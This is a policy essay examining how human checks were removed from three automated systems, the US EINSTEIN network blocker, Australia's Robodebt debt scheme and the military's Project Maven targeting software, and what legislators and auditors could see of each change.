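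Privacy impact assessments focus on data, so they are poorly suited to describing a new power to act. DHS reasoned in 2010 that blocking involved no new categories of information, and noted that internet messages commonly fail to arrive for many technical reasons. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for EINSTEIN 3* (2013) did list the risk that the system might interrupt someone's communication with an agency without telling them. To address this risk, DHS proposed to test each countermeasure, keep it narrow, and release any email quarantined by mistake. The 2002 law led to disclosure of the blocking only because the traffic might contain personal information, so a system that blocked traffic without handling such information could have avoided the requirement.

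The 2013 assessment also lists eight sources of legal authority. Two are statutes that DHS describes in terms of information, one covering help and warnings about security incidents and the other covering receiving and sharing information about threats. Only the entry for Bush's directive, whose text was still secret, mentions prevention.

DHS had a reasonable answer to the charge that it lacked authority. Each agency signed an agreement allowing DHS to inspect and modify its traffic, and an agency can presumably filter its own mail or ask someone else to do it. Even so, one agency told GAO it was unsure whether laws protecting its sensitive information allowed it to take part.

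Congress expressly authorised the blocking in the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of December 2015, more than two years after E3A began. The Act required DHS to provide tools to detect and stop malicious traffic, and required civilian agencies to use them. Earlier that year, in July, the government had disclosed that hackers had compromised the background investigation files of 21.5 million people. The White House sped up the deployment of E3A that month.

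Because of the requirement, CISA told departments in *Addressing DNS Resolution on Federal Networks* to send their website lookups through E3A, even though E3A could not yet handle encrypted lookups, which are harder for attackers to monitor or alter. Agencies had to give up some of that protection to keep their traffic where E3A could block it.

The Act has a sunset clause, and Congress has often renewed it for only a few months. The U.S. Code's *Termination* lists six laws that have amended the clause since December 2022. In September 2026 the House voted to extend the authority to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). These deadlines have been too close together to prompt a serious review each time.

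### What the auditors found

GAO finished a restricted version of its audit in November 2015, a month before Congress made the system compulsory, and published the rest in January 2016. DHS had spent over $1.2 billion on EINSTEIN by the end of fiscal year 2014 and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by 2018.

EINSTEIN identified 297 incidents in fiscal year 2014, and DHS reported notifying the affected agencies in 18 minutes on average. But the system looked only for known patterns, not for unusual behaviour, which can reveal a new attack. GAO tested its coverage of 489 published vulnerabilities in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office, and found signatures for 29, or about 6 percent. Coverage of sophisticated, persistent attackers was better, with reasonable signatures for eight of the 12 threats tested and partial ones for the rest. DHS officials said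 that the system focused mainly on those attackers and that agencies had their own tools for common vulnerabilities.

Blocking was at an earlier stage. E3A could filter email and website lookups but not the content of web pages, and only 5 of the 23 major civilian agencies were receiving any blocking service. Some agencies worried that blocking would interfere with essential email, and others used internet providers that could not yet offer it.

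The audit's most serious finding was that DHS could not say how much good the system did. Its measure of blocking recorded whether a countermeasure had engaged, not whether the decision was correct or had prevented any harm. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson replied that E3A had blocked more than 700,000 threats and protected half of the government, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS’s Einstein Security System Has Limited Capabilities*. The claim about half of the government may be compatible with the audit, since agencies differ greatly in size and more had probably joined by then. The count of blocked threats has the weakness GAO had just described, because nobody outside DHS could tell how many of the blocks were mistakes or how many attacks an agency's own filters would have caught.

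In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers hid malicious code in a trusted company's software updates and got into several federal agencies. EINSTEIN had no signature for the attack. Federal News Network's *CISA lays out post-EINSTEIN future* (2023) reports that lawmakers questioned the roughly $6 billion spent on the system, and that officials answered that it was not designed to stop a new attack of this kind.

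### What replaced the blocker

CISA finished shutting down E3A in December 2023, but EINSTEIN 1 and 2 are still running. The main replacement for E3A is Protective DNS, which CISA launched in September 2022. According to CISA's *Protective Domain Name System Resolver Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the service checks every website lookup against lists of known threats, blocks or redirects any that match, and alerts CISA and the agency. It also covers phones and laptops away from the office, and agencies can add their own blocking rules. CISA therefore kept the ability to block traffic after shutting down the equipment DHS built for that purpose, and can now block it on more devices.

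CISA also moved its analysis tools into a new Cyber Analytic and Data System, which combines data from many sources so that analysts don't have to compare them by hand. The president's budget for 2027 proposed cutting the system's funding by 55 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, reported that the older programme containing EINSTEIN would get no funding under that budget.

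### Speed and mistakes

The best argument for automatic blocking is that people are too slow. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 90 percent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, so a warning that took 18 minutes would have come too late. People also can't keep up with the volume. EINSTEIN 2 produces about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, and CISA says its staff evaluate each one. At a minute per alert, that would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

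The same volume makes small error rates matter. Protective DNS handles more than 3 billion lookups a day, according to GovCIO Media's *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks*. If it wrongly blocked one lookup in a million, it would make more than 3,000 mistakes a day. The true rate has not been published. The closest evidence comes from the 2016 audit, in which five agencies judged 7 of the 56 warnings they received from DHS to be false alarms. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, but a false block could stop a veteran's email about a benefit claim, and the veteran might never find out why nobody replied.

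DHS could reasonably expect fewer errors from E3A than from the alerts, because its staff vetted each indicator before use. In fiscal year 2014 the blocking sensors used 389 indicators, while detection used about 2,300 active signatures. Most false blocks are easy to undo once someone notices them. For known threats, automatic blocking with a quick way to appeal seems better than having a person approve every block.

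That judgement is harder to extend to software that determines what counts as suspicious. Darktrace, a British security company, uses machine learning to model how each device on a customer's network normally behaves. In July 2025, Darktrace reported that its software had detected an intrusion at an American chemicals company that April, in which attackers were installing a hidden means of access called Auto-Color. Without waiting for approval, the software restricted the affected device to its usual activity for 30 minutes. Darktrace's analysts then extended the restriction by 24 hours.

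Darktrace has reason to publicise its successes, and one success doesn't show how often the software restricts healthy devices. The response was sensibly limited, because it was brief, left normal work possible and gave people time to investigate. But the human check was weaker than in E3A, where DHS staff approved each threat on the list before a provider could block it. Darktrace's customers only give the software general permission to act. Unusual behaviour is also often innocent, as when an office sends far more data than usual on the day of a deadline.

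EINSTEIN went from monitoring traffic to blocking it through two changes. A new technical connection put the blocker in the traffic's path, and people stopped checking individual messages. President Bush made the decision in a 2008 directive, and DHS carried it out. A Senate committee heard about the directive in a closed session within about two months. Congress as a whole could read about the planned blocking after about two years, in a public privacy assessment. The new legal power came almost eight years after the directive.

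## Robodebt: an Australian welfare check that began issuing debts

The Australian government took investigators out of a check on welfare payments to save money, whereas the operators of EINSTEIN stopped checking individual messages mainly because attacks move too fast for people. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits office Centrelink, demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Many of them owed nothing, and the department's method of calculating the debts was unlawful.

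The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed how the welfare check began issuing debts. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government.

### The check before 2015

People on income support in Australia declare what they earn each fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. For years Human Services compared these declarations with the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office, and a computer flagged the cases that didn't match.

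A mismatch could mean that someone had hidden income, or it could have an innocent explanation. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's overview, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the gap, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

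### How the department dropped the investigation

In 2014 managers in the department's compliance branch were under pressure to find savings. The department had 866,857 possible overpayments to review from the three financial years from 2010 to 2013. At 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed about 43 years to review them all. The branch proposed a review process that did not involve an investigator.

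1. The computer compared the tax office's figure with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in which the employer said the person had worked. Employers often gave the whole financial year.
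4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded an overpayment, to which the department could add a 10 percent penalty. It then took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

The new process shifted the burden of proof from officers to recipients, who now had to find evidence, sometimes from five years earlier, that they did not owe a debt. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Staff also left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

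If a recipient did not respond, the department used averaging. In pilots in 2015, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Many former recipients had probably moved since the welfare department last had their address. The welfare department went ahead anyway, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

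People were still involved at some stages. From July 2015 staff ran the process by hand while engineers built the online system, and they too used averaged income when a recipient didn't respond. In early 2017, after a public outcry, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before averaging. Between 52 and 66 percent of debts in the following financial years still relied on averaging. The department's procedures required staff to use the averaged figure, so this was not automation bias. Putting an employee back into the process did not restore the search for evidence, which was the human check that had protected recipients.

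### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt did not use machine learning. Its central calculation was a division followed by a comparison. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) also treats it as a flawed rule rather than advanced AI.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight.

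| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Whether she claimed benefit | No | Yes |

The system therefore calculates that she had A$13,000 of undeclared income in the months when she had none. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her payment by A$450, to A$50. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850, or A$6,435 with a 10 percent penalty, although she owes nothing.

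Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If a man on the same benefit all year hides A$2,000 he earned in a single fortnight, he is overpaid by A$500. Spread over 26 fortnights, his earnings average about A$77 a fortnight, which is below the A$100 limit, so the system finds no debt.

The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, or when the employer reports the exact dates of a steady job. But people on benefits often have irregular work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, says students are particularly exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

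Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts staff had worked out by hand, and found that just over 95 percent differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but averaging gave a different answer too often to replace a proper investigation.

### The savings target and the bill

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from the new income matching. The estimate assumed that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches involved large debts. But staff had already reviewed the most promising 20,000 or so from each year, and had probably recovered most of the money.

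Ministers later extended the scheme to more years and raised the target. The Attorney-General's Department gives the final figures from the Royal Commission:

| | A$ million |
| --- | --- |
| Savings in the budget, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | 4,772 |
| Estimated savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net loss | 565 |

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts. According to the Royal Commission, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, presumably because it includes people who never paid. Some recipients had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because the department had stopped investigating.

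The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

### The advice that Cabinet did not see

In late 2014 Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law. Social Services' lawyers warned that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with that law, which bases the benefit on what a person actually earns each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. He signed a document agreeing that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes.

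Within two weeks, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. The plan was the same, but officials had removed any mention of averaging and added that there would be no change in how the department assessed income. By leaving out the legal problem, they also avoided a vote in Parliament. The Royal Commission noted that a bill to permit averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively and would "certainly have encountered parliamentary and public opposition".

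The legal warnings continued for almost five years.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What the departments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | Left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
| March 2017 | A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Did not appeal, and kept averaging in other cases |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | Paid for draft advice but never had it finished |
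| March 2019 | The government's solicitors | Took five months to ask for the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Told the minister five weeks later |

The tribunal could have stopped the scheme much earlier. Several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services recalculated the debt in each of those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. This was easy because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem couldn't find out that anyone had won.

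### The Ombudsman's two reports

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017 and asked about the scheme's legal basis. Social Services obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had written the 2014 warning. The lawyer wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law to support this. Officials sent the Ombudsman the new advice and withheld the 2014 warning.

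They had to hand over the 2014 advice a few days later, after the Ombudsman's office learned from another document that the plan had once required legislation. Social Services explained that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. This was false, because the original plan had also let recipients correct it.

The Ombudsman therefore had the crucial warning before he published his report in April 2017, but he decided not to question the scheme's legality. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) lists failures of usability, transparency, planning and testing. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) quotes his finding that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". That was true if recipients supplied their income for every fortnight, but most did not. In January 2017, the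 department's figures showed that 76 percent of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

The Ombudsman's draft follow-up report in 2019 included a section on legality. The head of Human Services, Renée Leon, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Two weeks later the government's solicitors advised her department that averaging had no statutory basis in the case they had examined. She did not correct her statement, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on his earlier recommendations.

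### What Parliament knew

Members of Parliament heard about the wrong debts within months of the online launch. Andrew Wilkie, an independent, says he raised the alarm in 2016 after distressed constituents came to his office. The Ombudsman's office told senators it had received 331 complaints between November 2016 and March 2017 (Parliament of Australia). A Senate committee opened an inquiry in 2017. Its chair, Rachel Siewert, said many people had asked the committee to withhold their names, which suggested to her that they were afraid to speak out (Pro Bono Australia, 2017).

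The committee criticised the scheme, but ministers and officials responded by citing the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. They also insisted publicly that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Senators had plenty of evidence that the debts were unfair and often wrong, and could have worked out the averaging error themselves, but they did not have the government lawyers' opinion that averaging might be unlawful.

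A Senate committee can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for. Social Services generally kept its legal advice confidential and shared it with other departments only when they asked. When a second Senate inquiry asked for legal advice on the scheme, the government refused, claiming public interest immunity. In the inquiry's final report in 2022, *Accountability and justice*, the committee was still asking when the government had realised that the scheme was not legally sound.

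In 2016 Parliament passed a savings law that removed a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts and let the department stop some debtors from leaving the country. Members voted for these measures without knowing that the department had legal advice against its method of calculating the debts.

The Royal Commission could say much more about how officials had misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman than about what they had told Parliament, because parliamentary privilege limited its use of evidence given to parliamentary committees.

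### The court cases that ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. After the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt, the government settled and agreed to a court declaration saying so.

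On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Recipients began a class action the same day. The government settled it a year later with A$112 million in compensation, on top of the refunds, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that ministers planned a law to exempt about 125,000 people's payments from tax and income tests.

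### Reforms and findings against individuals

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It said that proposals to Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation, that officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal should publish significant welfare decisions. It also said the government should consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Agencies would have to tell people when they use automation and let experts examine the underlying rules.

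The government accepted most of these recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but accepting a recommendation to "consider" a law commits a government to very little. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. The law professor Terry Carney had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member and then published an article on its legal flaws. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms as a whole protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

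Rules for automated decisions seem to have made the least progress. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, Chaney 2026). *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger 2026) reported that Parliament passed a bill on disability support that August, amid fears of another Robodebt and denials about automation.

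The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. According to Curtis in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, it reasoned that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that it could not impose penalties itself. It later reversed this decision and investigated.

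The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced findings of serious corrupt conduct against two former officials. The commission found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled Social Services officers in 2015 during work on the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either for prosecution, and both had retired, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

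The anti-corruption body cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The anti-corruption body instead blamed the departments' poor advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the body's findings also support his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Staff had used averaging before 2015, but seldom, and usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real earnings.

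Robodebt began issuing debts because the government removed the human check. Human Services officials designed the change, Morrison approved its development, and Cabinet adopted it in 2015 without a clear account of what it involved. Parliament learned of the wrong debts from constituents and the press about a year and a half after the scheme began in July 2015. It learned that averaging was unlawful through a court case, more than four years after the scheme began. It got a full account of the 2014 legal advice from the Royal Commission, more than eight years after the lawyers wrote it.

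## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to proposing targets

The Australian government took investigators out of its welfare check, but officials say a person still decides on every strike in Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme. The work leading up to that decision changed between 2017 and 2026. Software that had marked objects in drone video came to propose targets, rank the weapons that could hit them and send the order to the unit that fires.

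### Sorting drone video

By 2017 American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. In April that year Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up a small team to apply AI to the problem. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), told the team to start with software that would detect and classify objects in the video and raise alerts, to support the campaign against Islamic State. If that succeeded, the team was to bring similar technology to other areas of intelligence. The memo did not mention choosing weapons or ordering strikes.

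Breaking Defense (2017) said the project was "not SkyNet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to the Department of Defense, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, said the team was focusing on 38 classes of object. He hoped the software would let one analyst do two or three times as much work, and did not expect AI to select targets in combat any time soon.

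Google supplied some of the early technology. When its role became public in March 2018, the company said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and that June Google announced it would not renew the contract. Palantir, whose software the police in Hesse use, became the main contractor.

Google accurately described the software's output as labels, but the analysts who read those labels worked for a military that was bombing people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most of the surveillance covered the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed,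 and the ground commander called in the attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

At Barisha the software only detected an object and raised an alert, as Work had asked in his memo. The journalist Katrina Manson revealed its part in the strike in a 2026 book. Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, but outsiders can't tell whether the software contributed because the military still keeps secret how many strikes Maven has aided.

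### From a label to a recommended strike

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much of the later development in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test in the summer of 2020, three years after the memo. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed that it had found a tank, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

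Palantir builds the current product, the Maven Smart System. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Before Maven, analysts moved between eight or nine separate systems, and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The Maven Smart System puts the data on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

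Possible targets appear on the screen in yellow boxes. A user selects one, and the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program.

| Addition | What the software does | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection, from 2017 | Marks objects in drone video | Identifies the object, decides whether to attack it, arranges the attack |
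| Link to a launcher, 2020 exercise | Suggests a target and sends a message to the launcher | Confirms the target before the message goes |
| Shared map | Combines drone, satellite, radar and other data | Checks the labels and judges what matters |
| Weapon matching | Ranks the weapons that could hit the target | Chooses one and orders the strike |
| Language models, from late 2024 | Summarise documents, look for patterns, suggest plans | Judges the suggestions and approves a plan |

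Maven began with analysis, labelling drone video, and moved into selection, proposing targets. These are two of the four stages between a sensor and an effect. The operator can still refuse every option but mostly works from choices the system has prepared.

The language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarises documents. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, rank them by importance, and produce a new list once damage reports came in. These accounts are compatible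 if another part of the system chooses which sites to list, since Claude's summaries can still move a site up the list.

### Staff numbers and speed

The most quoted figure for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The figure measures how much work the cell could get through during exercises, when targeting errors don't kill anyone.

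C4ISRNET reported that the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, or roughly 42 and 208 an hour. She also said that the ability to cross-check targets was declining as the process sped up, although commanders still made the final decision.

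The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. The pace later fell to 300–500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

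Outsiders can't work out from these rates how long anyone spent checking each target, because they don't know how many reviewers there were or how many new targets needed checking. The military had compiled much of its target list over decades, and Albergotti reports that people normally look at each planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

A faster system also needs more targets. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was reportedly telling his superiors that the target list for Iran was mostly exhausted, though the war was not over. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress towards winning.

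### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182. The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, described in Air Force Times, the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

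A preliminary military inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike, two American officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). It had still not released them by 26 November. Public information about the cause therefore comes mostly from anonymous sources, whose accounts differ.

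In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said that the base was a fixed target on the old list, and that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. Officials also told the *New York Times* that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems did not share data, according to a later *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, which were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,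 report reveals*. If this is right, part of the failure was the opposite of automation bias, because people disregarded the software's warnings.

By September, reports attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) said that the unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gave a similar account. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

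Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final call. They are probably right, since no report describes Maven firing on its own. But a person's approval does not show what that person checked. If the software recommended the site from an outdated record and an officer approved it without further checks, the same mistake could be called either "human error" or "reliance on AI".

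The accounts conflict over where the target came from. If the site was already on the old list and Maven only helped to schedule the strike, the same thing could have happened without Maven. If Maven proposed the site, it may have worked so fast that people didn't have time to question a bad record. The Pentagon's findings could settle this.

American forces made deadly mistakes long before Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Albergotti argues that more AI might have saved the school, because software can compare old and new satellite images and search the internet for every address on a list. That is plausible, but someone has to request those checks. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm,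 told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and so don't get them.

### Whether officers defer to software

No published experiment reproduces a targeting cell on the first day of a war. The closest evidence on future officers is the West Point study, in which participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. That result gives some reason to doubt that officers simply follow the software's advice. It is weaker evidence about a team that has seen the software be right for months and has hundreds of targets waiting.

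In a much larger experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary adults and no lives depended on their answers, but the pattern matters for Maven because its use has spread quickly. CSIS puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025 and infers about 80,000 a year later. Many of the new users may know only a little about AI and so rely on Maven too much.

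During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as threats. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The crews believed they might have only seconds before an enemy missile landed. Someone approving a strike on a fixed building usually has longer, unless commanders set too fast a pace.

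The evidence suggests that deference depends on training and time at least as much as on rank. If so, cutting the staff who look for civilian harm would matter even if the software stayed the same. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Pentagon had cut back an office that Congress created to protect civilians in war.

### What Congress can see

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

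Congress has attached reporting duties to the directive through its annual defence acts. Under the act for 2024, the department must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 adds a duty to report waivers.

Maven can fall outside all of this because a person selects the target and orders the strike. The directive has a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons, for systems that engage only targets an operator has chosen. These systems generally don't need the senior review, and the definition expressly allows them to identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and prioritize them. Software that only advises an officer may not count as a weapon system. So Maven could go from marking trucks to ranking targets across a country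 without a change to the directive, a waiver or a new autonomous weapon to report.

There are reasons to treat advisory systems and autonomous weapons separately. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics often lump very different military systems together, and that an objection to one kind may not apply to another. For example, a missile that picks its own target raises problems that a map does not. But the rule depends only on whether a person makes the decision, not on how long the decision takes or how often the person disagrees. Maven would have the same legal classification whether an officer approved every suggestion within seconds or investigated each one for a day.

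Congress can follow Maven in other ways, mainly through its funding. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the Maven Smart System to become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. The budget request for 2027 included $2.3 billion for it and a related system for managing battles. Congress can see from these figures that the programme is growing, but not that its software has moved from analysis to selection.

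In March, 46 Senate Democrats and then more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the Minab strike, and the House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July, *Release the Minab Report*, a Truthdig opinion piece, complained that Congress had still not seen them.

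### Anthropic's two bans

For a time, a supplier's contract also limited military AI. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon had accepted these restrictions, but demanded that Anthropic drop them and allow "any lawful use" when the two sides renegotiated a July 2025 contract.

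The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Elected governments and legislatures make the laws of war and surveillance, and a general can't plan around a supplier who might object to a legal operation. The argument's weakness is that "lawful" allows a great deal when Congress has set few rules. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directive as long as it tells Congress afterwards.

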